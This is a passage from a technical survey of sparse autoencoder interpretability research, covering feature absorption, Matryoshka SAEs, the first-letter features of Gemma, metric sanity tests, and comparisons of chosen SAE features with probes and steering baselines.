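At an L0 of 640, the gaps have closed, but the average letter feature fires on at least half of the tokens for each of about nine letters. The best F1, in the middle column, is still mediocre.

A low absorption rate doesn't guarantee good recall. The rate for ReLU SAEs never exceeded 7.8%, but in the sparsest of them the letter features fired on only 9–70% of their letter's tokens. The absorption measure didn't count the missed tokens because no other feature had taken them over.

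### What newer designs have changed

The most successful remedy so far is the Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann and colleagues, named after the nested Russian dolls. It puts the features in a fixed order and requires the first few thousand to rebuild the activation on their own, then a larger set that includes them, and so on up to the whole SAE. Apart from a small auxiliary term, the loss adds up the errors of all these attempts:

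$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m}$ is the activation rebuilt from only the first $m$ features. In the main experiment, $m$ was 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 or 65,536.

Suppose the feature for s is among the first 2,048 and the one for "short" comes later. The smallest set then has to reconstruct $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$ without the word feature. The squared error is 1 if the letter feature fires, because it supplies $\mathbf{p}$, and 2 if it doesn't. Absorption therefore now increases the error in every set that contains the letter feature without the word feature.

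In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It needed one feature per letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. But it explained 70% of the variance rather than 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), absorption in SAEBench generally gets worse as SAEs get wider, but Matryoshka SAEs are the exception.

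The loss limits this protection in two ways. If two features belong to the same nested group, every attempt at reconstruction includes both or neither, so one can still absorb the other. A broad but rare concept also might not get into an early group as easily as first letters, which are common.

The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for Gemma 3 are trained with a Matryoshka loss, as *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) notes. The older SAEs for Gemma 2 aren't, so relying on a single broad feature is riskier with them.

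Other SAE designs have had mixed results in reducing splitting and absorption. *Tree SAE* (2026), which builds a hierarchy into the SAE, does about as well as Matryoshka, whereas SAEs with a matching-pursuit encoder do worse than ordinary Top-K ones. *C²R* (2026), which adds a penalty for features that are inconsistent across samples, reports the lowest rates of both problems among methods that reconstruct activations accurately. That comparison leaves out Matryoshka SAEs, so it doesn't show whether C²R is better than Matryoshka.

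Small differences between such designs are hard to trust. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE three times each, and on several SAEBench scores a different variant scored best each time. Chanin didn't test the absorption score, but a drop from 0.49 to 0.05 is far larger than the differences that proved unreliable.

### What Gemma's letter features respond to

Absorption makes a feature too narrow, but Zhang and colleagues found that the features for letters in Gemma-2-2B are more often too broad. They used 36 SAEs for layer 12, which included ReLU and Top-K models at three widths and six levels of sparsity. They used all 168,964 tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, with or without a leading space.

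The match for each letter was again the most selective feature that fired on at least 70% of tokens starting with that letter. A match counted as a good fit if, on new tokens, it still fired on at least 70% of those starting with the letter and at least 70% of its firings were on such tokens. Only 5% of the 936 SAE-letter pairs met this standard (9% for Top-K SAEs and 2% for ReLU SAEs). A probe on the model's activations identified first letters with an accuracy of 0.958, so the activations did contain the information.

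In the most common case, 55% of the combinations, the feature fired on nearly all of the letter's tokens and covered no other letter, but its region was 2.7 times as large as the letter's, so only about a third of its firings were on that letter. When Zhang and colleagues picked the feature with the highest F1 instead of using the 70% rule, they got the same feature in 63% of cases and the share of good fits was still 5%, so the rule doesn't explain the poor fits.

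The extra tokens tend to have the letter in second position. The features fired on 25–90% of the tokens with the letter second but not first, and on 3–27% of the tokens with it in neither position. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the features track roughly "the letter near the start". But in "getBean" and "listBox", the b comes fourth or fifth and begins a new word, so the feature for b may also respond to the starts of words inside a token.

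They also asked a language model to describe these features. For each feature, the model saw 30 tokens on which it fired and 30 on which it didn't, then wrote a short rule. The rule for the b feature had an F1 of 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The held-out sample contained fixed numbers of firing and non-firing tokens, which understates the false positives of a broad rule.

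For example, suppose a feature fires on 10,000 of the 169,000 tokens in a vocabulary, and a rule describing the feature accepts 95% of those 10,000 and 9% of the rest. On a sample with equal numbers of each, the rule's F1 is 0.93. On the whole vocabulary, it correctly accepts 9,500 tokens but wrongly accepts about 14,300, and its F1 falls to 0.56. A rule that passes a balanced test may therefore be wrong about most of the tokens it accepts.

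### From a concept to its features and back

We can see what an SAE can distinguish by collecting every feature that fires on all of a concept $C$, then collecting every input on which all those features fire. These inputs include all of $C$, but they may also include others that the features don't distinguish from $C$.

Suppose an SAE has only two relevant features:

| Texts | Bat-and-ball feature | Bases feature |
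|---|---|---|
| 500 about baseball | fires | fires |
| 100 about softball | fires | fires |
| 200 about cricket | fires | silent |

Both features qualify for baseball, and the texts that have both are the 600 about baseball and softball. Starting from softball gives the same 600 texts, so the SAE merges the two sports. Only the bat-and-ball feature qualifies for cricket, and all 800 texts have it. A concept lattice arranges all such regions, placing smaller ones below the larger ones that contain them. Here the region for baseball and softball lies below the region for cricket, even though baseball is not a kind of cricket.

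A feature chosen for one concept may also fit another better. In the example, the bat-and-ball feature chosen for cricket has an F1 of 0.40 for cricket but 0.77 for baseball, because baseball fills more of its region.

This helps explain why, in the artificial data of Zhang and colleagues, about 80% of the groups chosen for broad clusters matched a different cluster better, compared with under 5% of those chosen for narrow clusters. A region that holds several clusters can fit all of them about equally well, so the intended cluster is the best match only some of the time. When the intended cluster is narrow, every other cluster lies at least partly outside the region.

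Whether a concept counts as broad in this sense depends on the SAE. The clusters had no hierarchy, yet regions chosen for inner clusters covered 92–95% of the clusters further out, while regions chosen for outer clusters covered 70–73% of the inner ones. This is probably because a feature fires on everything beyond its boundary, so a feature that fires on an inner cluster also fires on whatever lies behind it.

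Zhang and colleagues used spelling to test whether an SAE preserves a known hierarchy. Every token that starts with "st" also starts with s, so the feature for "st" should fire only where the feature for s also fires. They tested 58,104 such pairs, including some based on word lists, and only 0.8% were properly nested. In 39%, both concepts matched the same feature, and in 29%, neither feature lay within the other. For example, the best match for "tw" in one SAE was the feature for w instead of one nested under the feature for t. The w feature fires on "tw" because the w is near the start.

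Semantic groups had the same problem. Weekdays had their own features, but the feature for "time" usually didn't fire where these did. So even a good feature for a broad concept may not fire on every special case.

Going the other way, from nested regions to related concepts, works better when the outer feature is rare. When one feature's region lay inside that of another that fired on less than 1% of tokens, the inner feature was a kind of the outer one in 70% of the tested pairs. For example, the features for Reuters and CNN lay inside one for news media. But 87% of the nested features had an outer feature that fired on more than 10% of tokens, and the inner feature was a kind of the outer one in only 3% of the tested pairs in that group.

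### Two accounts of absorption

Chanin and colleagues describe absorption as happening within a hierarchy, as when a feature for the narrow concept "short" fires in place of the feature for the broad concept "starts with s". Zhang and colleagues argue that absorption is usually an overlap between two of the model's own concepts, neither of which contains the other.

The main example is a Top-K SAE in which the feature for s misses 682 test tokens. Other features absorb 486 of these, and one of them accounts for 306. That feature fires on the letters "st" anywhere in a token, and only 56% of the tokens it fires on start with s. The rest include "estanding", "isStatic" and "RestController". When "s near the start" and "contains st" both apply, as in "stasis", the SAE uses the more specific feature, "contains st".

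Across all the SAEs, Zhang and colleagues found 7,067 absorbing features, and none lay inside the region of the letter feature it replaced. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an absorbing feature fires where the letter feature does not, which already makes it unlikely to lie inside that feature's region. A feature for "short" could fail the same test even though "short" always starts with s.

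About half of the absorbing features' tokens don't start with the letter, which is better evidence than the "st" example. Many of these features cover a word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "zuhause", and a meaning shared across languages is not a special case of a first letter. The "st" example is less clear because all three of the exceptions above have an s among their first three letters, so "st" may be closer to a special case of "s near the start" than the 56% suggests.

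The proof by Chanin and colleagues covers only the case where the narrow concept never occurs without the broad one. In a further toy experiment, partial absorption still appeared when the narrow concept occurred alone 5% of the time. If it occurred alone half of the time, the absorbed direction would often add a letter that isn't there, and SAE training would have to balance that error against the gain in sparsity.

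The reason a letter feature misses a token can also differ. In the proof, the letter feature's encoder cancels its own response to "short". In Top-K SAEs, Zhang and colleagues found that the letter feature usually still had a positive pre-activation on the tokens it missed, but it was not among the K largest. The pre-activations in such an SAE can therefore show a response that is missing from the final feature values.

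The word also has a third meaning. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), a different group, use "absorption" for the case where an SAE keeps a feature for fruit and has none for apples, bananas or pears. Their model has a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each firing feature. Suppose an input involves $k$ fruits at once, and each differs from fruit in general by a vector of length $\alpha$. Separate features cost $\lambda k$ and make no error, while the fruit feature alone costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The fruit feature is cheaper when

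$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With only one fruit, it is never more efficient. The reverse happens with "short", where the specific feature still activates and the general one does not, so an absorption rate is hard to interpret without its definition.

Adding absorbing features to an "any" group causes no new false alarms if they are true special cases of the concept. If they only overlap with it, as "st" does with s, each addition lowers precision by bringing in unrelated inputs.

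Either way, a good first step is to list the positive examples that the chosen feature misses. For baseball, one would check whether any other feature fires on the missed texts and is much more common on baseball texts than on others. Across the 36 SAEs, the share of misses with such a replacement feature correlated strongly with the absorption rate (0.95), while the overall miss rate hardly did (0.15).

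If no replacement feature is found, the language model itself may represent those examples weakly. For instance, the feature for b missed many Indonesian verbs that start with "ber-". Of the 84 missed verbs that the probe classified correctly, only one had been absorbed. Adding more features from the same SAE is unlikely to capture such examples.

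## How can a choice be tested, and do chosen features beat simpler methods?

A feature can rank first for a concept such as baseball and still be a poor choice, because the ranking comes from one set of texts, one SAE and thousands of competing candidates. The choice can be tested by changing these conditions and checking whether the feature still does well. Even if it does, it may be no better than a linear probe or a plain prompt, so it should be compared with those too.

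### Repeating the selection under other conditions

The easiest check is to score the feature on held-out texts from the same source. If the score drops sharply, the feature ranked highly partly by chance, and the selection needs more examples or fewer candidates.

The next check measures precision at a realistic class balance. Feature C has a precision of 0.65 when 5% of the texts are about baseball, but only about 0.03 when 0.1% are. C can still represent baseball, but it needs a higher firing threshold, or a second feature to remove false alarms, before anyone uses it to search a large collection.

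Testing a feature on text from another domain can show that it is narrower than it seemed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B that detects the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On sentences translated into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64. The feature doesn't fire on the French phrase, so it is a bad choice for representing the idea of a living room, even though it detects the English phrase very well.

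Another test is to train a second SAE on the same data from a different random start and check whether the chosen feature recurs. Most features fail a strict version of this test. Chanin cites work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose in which only about 30% recurred. However, we can't conclude much about the concept from a missing match, because two SAEs can divide the same information differently. It is more useful to repeat the whole selection in the second SAE and compare held-out scores. If another feature or group does equally well there, the result doesn't depend on the training run. If nothing does, the original feature may still work in its own SAE, but it is weak evidence about how the language model represents baseball.

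Finally, one can run the same selection on random features, or on an SAE for a language model with random parameters. If the best feature from this control scores just as well, the original feature's high score doesn't show that training produced a baseball feature.

### Removing and adding labels

All these checks rely on a score that drops when a feature and a concept stop matching, but many common scores hardly drop when this happens. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 scores that researchers use to judge descriptions of neurons, SAE features and similar units.

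Oikarinen and colleagues start with a unit and its correct concept, then corrupt the concept's labels in two ways. The Missing Labels Test removes each positive label with a probability of one half, which makes the concept too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds positive labels at random until there are about twice as many, which makes it too broad. A good scoring method should give a lower score in both tests. A method passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units in each test. They ran the tests on real vision and language models and on simulated neurons.

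Suppose a feature fires on exactly the 50 baseball texts in a dataset of 1,000, so that every score below starts at 1:

| Score | 25 labels removed | 50 labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| AUROC, firing only | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| MCC | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Precision can't detect the added labels, and recall can't detect the missing ones. AUROC falls by only 0.013 when half the labels are missing, and the drop shrinks as the concept gets rarer. It would be about 0.00025 if one text in a thousand were about baseball.

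Only F1, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision–recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of texts with both the firing and the label, divided by the number with either) passed both tests. Accuracy and rank correlation failed both. Precision, recall, AUROC and the difference in mean activation each failed one. The paper's names for some scores differ from the usual ones because Oikarinen and colleagues treat the concept as a prediction of the firing. Their "recall" is the precision in the table, and their "inverse AUC" is the AUROC.

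The choice of texts also affects the result. Pearson correlation passes the Extra Labels Test when texts are sampled evenly, but fails when half the sample comes from the texts with the highest activations. Researchers often sample this way to save money when a language model does the labelling.

A second experiment tested the metrics on neurons whose concept is known, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. Each metric scored every pairing of a neuron with a concept, and the experiment measured how consistently the correct pairs scored highest, with 1 being perfect. Correlation reached 0.88, F1 0.81, AUROC 0.76 and the difference in mean activation 0.70. Correlation may beat F1 because it uses the activation values, while F1 needs a firing threshold that suits every neuron.

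### From describing features to selecting them

These experiments test descriptions of a given feature, whereas selection involves comparing features for a given concept. The results also apply to selection, but some of the biases are reversed.

Suppose the 50 baseball texts from the earlier example are now labelled correctly. A narrow feature that fires on 25 of them and nothing else has an F1 of 0.67, and so does a broad feature that fires on all 50 and on 50 other texts. Their AUROCs are 0.75 and 0.97. AUROC hardly penalises firing outside the label, so it favours descriptions that are too specific when used to compare descriptions, and features that are too general when used to compare features.

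Swapping the firing and the label changes the precision–recall curve but not F1, intersection over union or correlation, so those three measures handle both tasks equally well. The version of the curve for selecting features ranks texts by activation. It failed only on simulated data where exactly half the texts were positive, so doubling the labels made every text a positive.

Oikarinen and colleagues point out that passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. F1 passes both, but it still depends on the class balance and can reward surface cues. Choosing features also involves many more comparisons than judging a few descriptions, so a high score is more likely to be due to chance.

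### Random networks and random features

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose parameters they replaced with random numbers. A language model then described a sample of features from each SAE and used the descriptions to predict where the features fire.

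In the larger models, the predictions were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones. They were near chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector. A random network's activations still carry information about the current token, which is enough for an SAE to learn features that are easy to describe.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, while in random models it stayed low because many features fired on only one or a few tokens. An SAE for a network that has learned nothing could therefore have a feature for the word "baseball", but it would be much harder to find one there that fires on "pitcher" in a match report and not in a recipe.

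They sampled features at random and didn't select any for a concept. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, come closer to testing selection. They kept the language model intact and made parts of the SAE random instead. Most of their experiments used SAEs with 73,728 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, in three versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values.
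- With a frozen encoder, the encoder rows stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random start.

They then used SAEBench's sparse probing to select one feature for each label, such as a person's profession, the sentiment of a review or the language of a text. In one comparison, at an L0 of 225, the fully trained SAE and the one with a frozen decoder both reached an accuracy of 0.70, while the one with a frozen encoder reached 0.65. Guessing would give 0.50.

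The frozen encoder is the most informative baseline for selection because it fixes each feature's detection direction before training. It still achieved three quarters of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of candidates, since among tens of thousands of features, some will line up with almost any concept by chance.

The other two baselines are only partly random. A frozen decoder is still paired with a trained encoder, which determines where features fire. A soft-frozen direction can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. This makes it less surprising that soft-frozen SAEs nearly match trained ones on the accuracy of feature descriptions (0.88 against 0.90).

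The experiment shows that an accuracy of 0.70 for the best of 73,728 features is unimpressive. A baseball feature should clearly beat the best baseball feature from a frozen-encoder SAE of the same size. Trained SAEs may still have good features, since an average over several tasks can hide a concept for which only the trained SAE has an excellent feature.

Results on an artificial dataset with 3,200 known features are a further reason for caution, especially with rare concepts. When some features were much more common than others, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while Top-K SAEs recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

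### Which benchmark scores to trust

People often use SAEBench scores to decide which SAE to search for features. Chanin checked how repeatable those scores are by running each test five times, with different random seeds, on a single SAE for Gemma-2-2B. If two SAEs are each tested once, the difference between them has to exceed the value in the last column to be reliable at the 95% level:

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
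|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, original 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

RAVEL checks whether someone can use features to change one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there.

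The two tests at the bottom select features and switch them off. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. It switches off the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the features that matter most to one probe and checks whether that probe loses more accuracy than probes for related classes.

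Chanin advises against using spurious correlation removal or targeted probe perturbation, although both sound like good tests of selection. With 500 features removed, the scores got worse as the SAE trained, so a barely trained SAE scored better than a finished one. On artificial data, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. With ten features removed, targeted probe perturbation scores had a correlation of about zero with the quality of the SAE's directions.

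Sparse probing on 113 datasets was the most reliable test, though even that struggled to separate similar SAEs. The rankings from different tests had an average correlation of 0.44 on four very different SAEs and 0.08 on four variants of one design. SAEBench can therefore help rule out a bad SAE, but it makes more sense to compare two similar ones directly on labelled baseball texts.

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. RAVEL's overall score varies very little between runs, but Korznikov and colleagues found that it was about the same for an SAE with a soft-frozen decoder (0.73) as for a fully trained one (0.72).

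### Chosen features against probes

A probe trained directly on the model's activations is the obvious alternative to a feature. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of their results are for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

Each SAE probe was a logistic regression fitted on the 16 or 128 features with the largest absolute difference in mean activation. The baselines were five ordinary classifiers trained directly on the model's activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network. All of them used only the last token of each text.

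Comparing the best of many SAE probes with a single baseline would favour the SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore picked the method that did best on validation data for each task and measured its AUROC on test data, both with and without SAE probes among the options. With up to 1,024 training examples, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

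They expected SAEs to do better in harder conditions, because a short list of meaningful features might prevent overfitting. So they cut the training data to as few as two examples and varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%. Neither change gave SAE probes an average advantage. They also flipped up to half of the training labels and changed the language or style of the test texts. Validation data would be misleading in those cases, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average.

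An earlier study by researchers at Anthropic reported a small advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's maximum over the whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, SAE probes won on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2% when using only the last token. They then improved how the baselines combined tokens by adding a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. This suggests that much of the apparent advantage came from using more of the text.

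Later work has mostly reached the same conclusion. According to Chanin, a report from Google DeepMind also found SAE probes worse than ordinary ones on a safety-related task. Kantamneni and colleagues mention a more favourable result by Gallifant and colleagues, who used all of an SAE's features and recorded only whether each one fired, but the baselines in that comparison used only one token.

SAE features were more useful for inspecting the data. One feature fires on ungrammatical sentences, and many of its apparent mistakes on CoLA, a grammar dataset, were errors in the labels. In a sample of 1,000 labels, the combined vote of three language models differed from the label 25% of the time. On the sentences with disputed labels, this single feature matched the vote better than the 128-feature probe and logistic regression did. A likely reason is that a single feature can't learn the errors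 in the training labels. Logistic regression could also reveal the bad labels, though.

A chosen feature should be compared with a probe trained on the same labels, whatever the feature will be used for. If the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.97 and the feature reaches 0.84, the activations contain a lot of information about baseball that the feature doesn't capture. If both reach 0.84, the labels or the language model may be the problem, and a different feature is unlikely to help much.

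### Steering towards a whole category

MAXBENCH compares SAE features with other steering methods. Appapogu and colleagues tested ten methods on four language models, using six concepts that each have many members: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. A good representation of animals should be exclusive, meaning that steering with it produces only animals and not also furniture, and complete, meaning that it produces animals of all kinds and not just dogs.

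To measure this, they draw random points $\mathbf{s}$ from a method's representation of the concept and pull the model's activation $\mathbf{h}$ towards each one:

$$\mathbf{h}' = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{s}$$

The strength $\alpha$ decreases as the model writes. A language model rates each answer for concept, instruction and fluency, as in AxBench. A diversity score, also from 0 to 2, measures how evenly the answers cover different animals and types of animal. The final score is the harmonic mean of all four scores.

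Five of the ten methods describe the concept as an affine subspace, which is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that doesn't have to pass through zero:

$$\mathbf{s} = L\mathbf{q} + \mathbf{b}$$

The columns of $L$ are the directions in which the concept varies, $\mathbf{q}$ holds random coefficients, and the offset $\mathbf{b}$ is the average activation over examples of the concept. For SAEs, the columns of $L$ are the decoder directions of up to 16 features with the highest MCC, and the offset is zero. These are the final scores for some of the methods:

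| Way of steering | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 1.12 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.25 |
| Affine subspace from differences between class means | 1.22 | 1.26 | 1.59 | 1.45 |
| Prompting | 1.71 | 1.61 | 0.98 | 1.75 |
| One mean-difference direction | 1.10 | 0.74 | 1.04 | 1.14 |
| Random points around the concept's average | 0.32 | 0.31 | 1.39 | 0.63 |

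SAE features scored below the affine subspace on every model, and below prompting on every model except the smallest, where the two tied. The scores vary a lot between concepts, with standard deviations of up to about 0.5, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence that one method is better.

The SAE features' main weakness was exclusivity, as they didn't produce the concept often enough. On Gemma-3-27B, they scored 0.96 for the concept, while the affine subspace scored 1.34. Diversity was about the same, at 1.42 for the SAE features and 1.41 for the subspace. On that model, the SAE features also produced more animals, countries, plants and vehicles from outside the example set than any other method, so they were evidently not limited to the examples used to select them.

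Much of the affine methods' advantage comes from the offset. When Appapogu and colleagues set the offset to zero, those methods scored lower on all four models. On Gemma-3-1B, even random points around the concept's average beat the SAE features. Random points did badly on the other three models, so the directions matter too.

A zero offset is especially harmful with this kind of steering. The average over animal examples includes the large component that all activations share, but a random mixture of a few decoder directions mostly doesn't, so pulling the activation towards that mixture probably removes something the model needs. Ordinary SAE steering avoids this because it only adds to the activation. The random coefficients can also be negative, unlike the values an SAE produces, although Appapogu and colleagues tried two ways of sampling from the SAE features and kept the better one.

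### Is the choice to blame, or the shape?

If SAE features lose to simpler methods, the evidence so far points mostly to causes other than choosing the wrong features or features having the wrong shape for the concept, though both are possible.

When a single ReLU or JumpReLU feature does worse than logistic regression, either the SAE didn't learn a suitable feature, as with the tench photographs, or the selection method didn't find it. The convex-hull condition from Zhang and colleagues can't explain the difference, because both classifiers use one flat boundary and the condition limits them equally.

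Poor feature choice is also unlikely to be the main reason SAE probes did worse than simpler methods in the experiments of Kantamneni and colleagues. Even their larger probes, which could assign any weights to 128 features, did worse. The researchers shortlisted features by scoring each one separately, so they may have left out some that are useful only in combination. But probes did better with more features and with denser SAEs, which suggests that the information was spread over many features or missing from the SAE.

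Feature choice also explains only part of the steering results. On AxBench, selecting features by AUROC made detection much better but didn't improve steering, while filtering them by their effects on the output raised steering scores. In MAXBENCH, the SAE features and the affine methods both span flat subspaces, so the gap between them comes from the directions and the offset.

Using curved shapes instead of flat subspaces has made only a small difference so far. For days of the week, Appapogu and colleagues also fitted a closed curve through the average activations of the seven days. On Gemma-3-27B, the curve scored 1.93, the best flat subspace 1.84 and the SAE features 1.31. On Llama-3.1-8B, the curve scored 1.71 and the best flat subspace 1.81.

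For a particular concept, one can locate the loss by comparing a series of detectors on the same held-out texts. The AUROC values here are invented:

| Detector | AUROC | What the gain over the previous row suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen baseball feature | 0.84 | |
| Best single feature found with other scores | 0.86 | The selection score missed a better feature |
| Probe on 16 SAE features | 0.94 | The concept is spread over several features |
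| Linear probe on the SAE's rebuilt activations | 0.95 | The 16 features leave something out |
| Linear probe on the original activations | 0.97 | The SAE lost some of the information |
| Non-linear probe on the original activations | 0.97 | The concept needs a curved or broken boundary |

The largest gain here, 0.08, comes from using several features, so choosing a group would help far more than trying another selection score. The last row shows no further gain, so a flat boundary is good enough. If the SAE's rebuilt activations had scored only 0.87, a different SAE would help more, perhaps one trained on more sports text.
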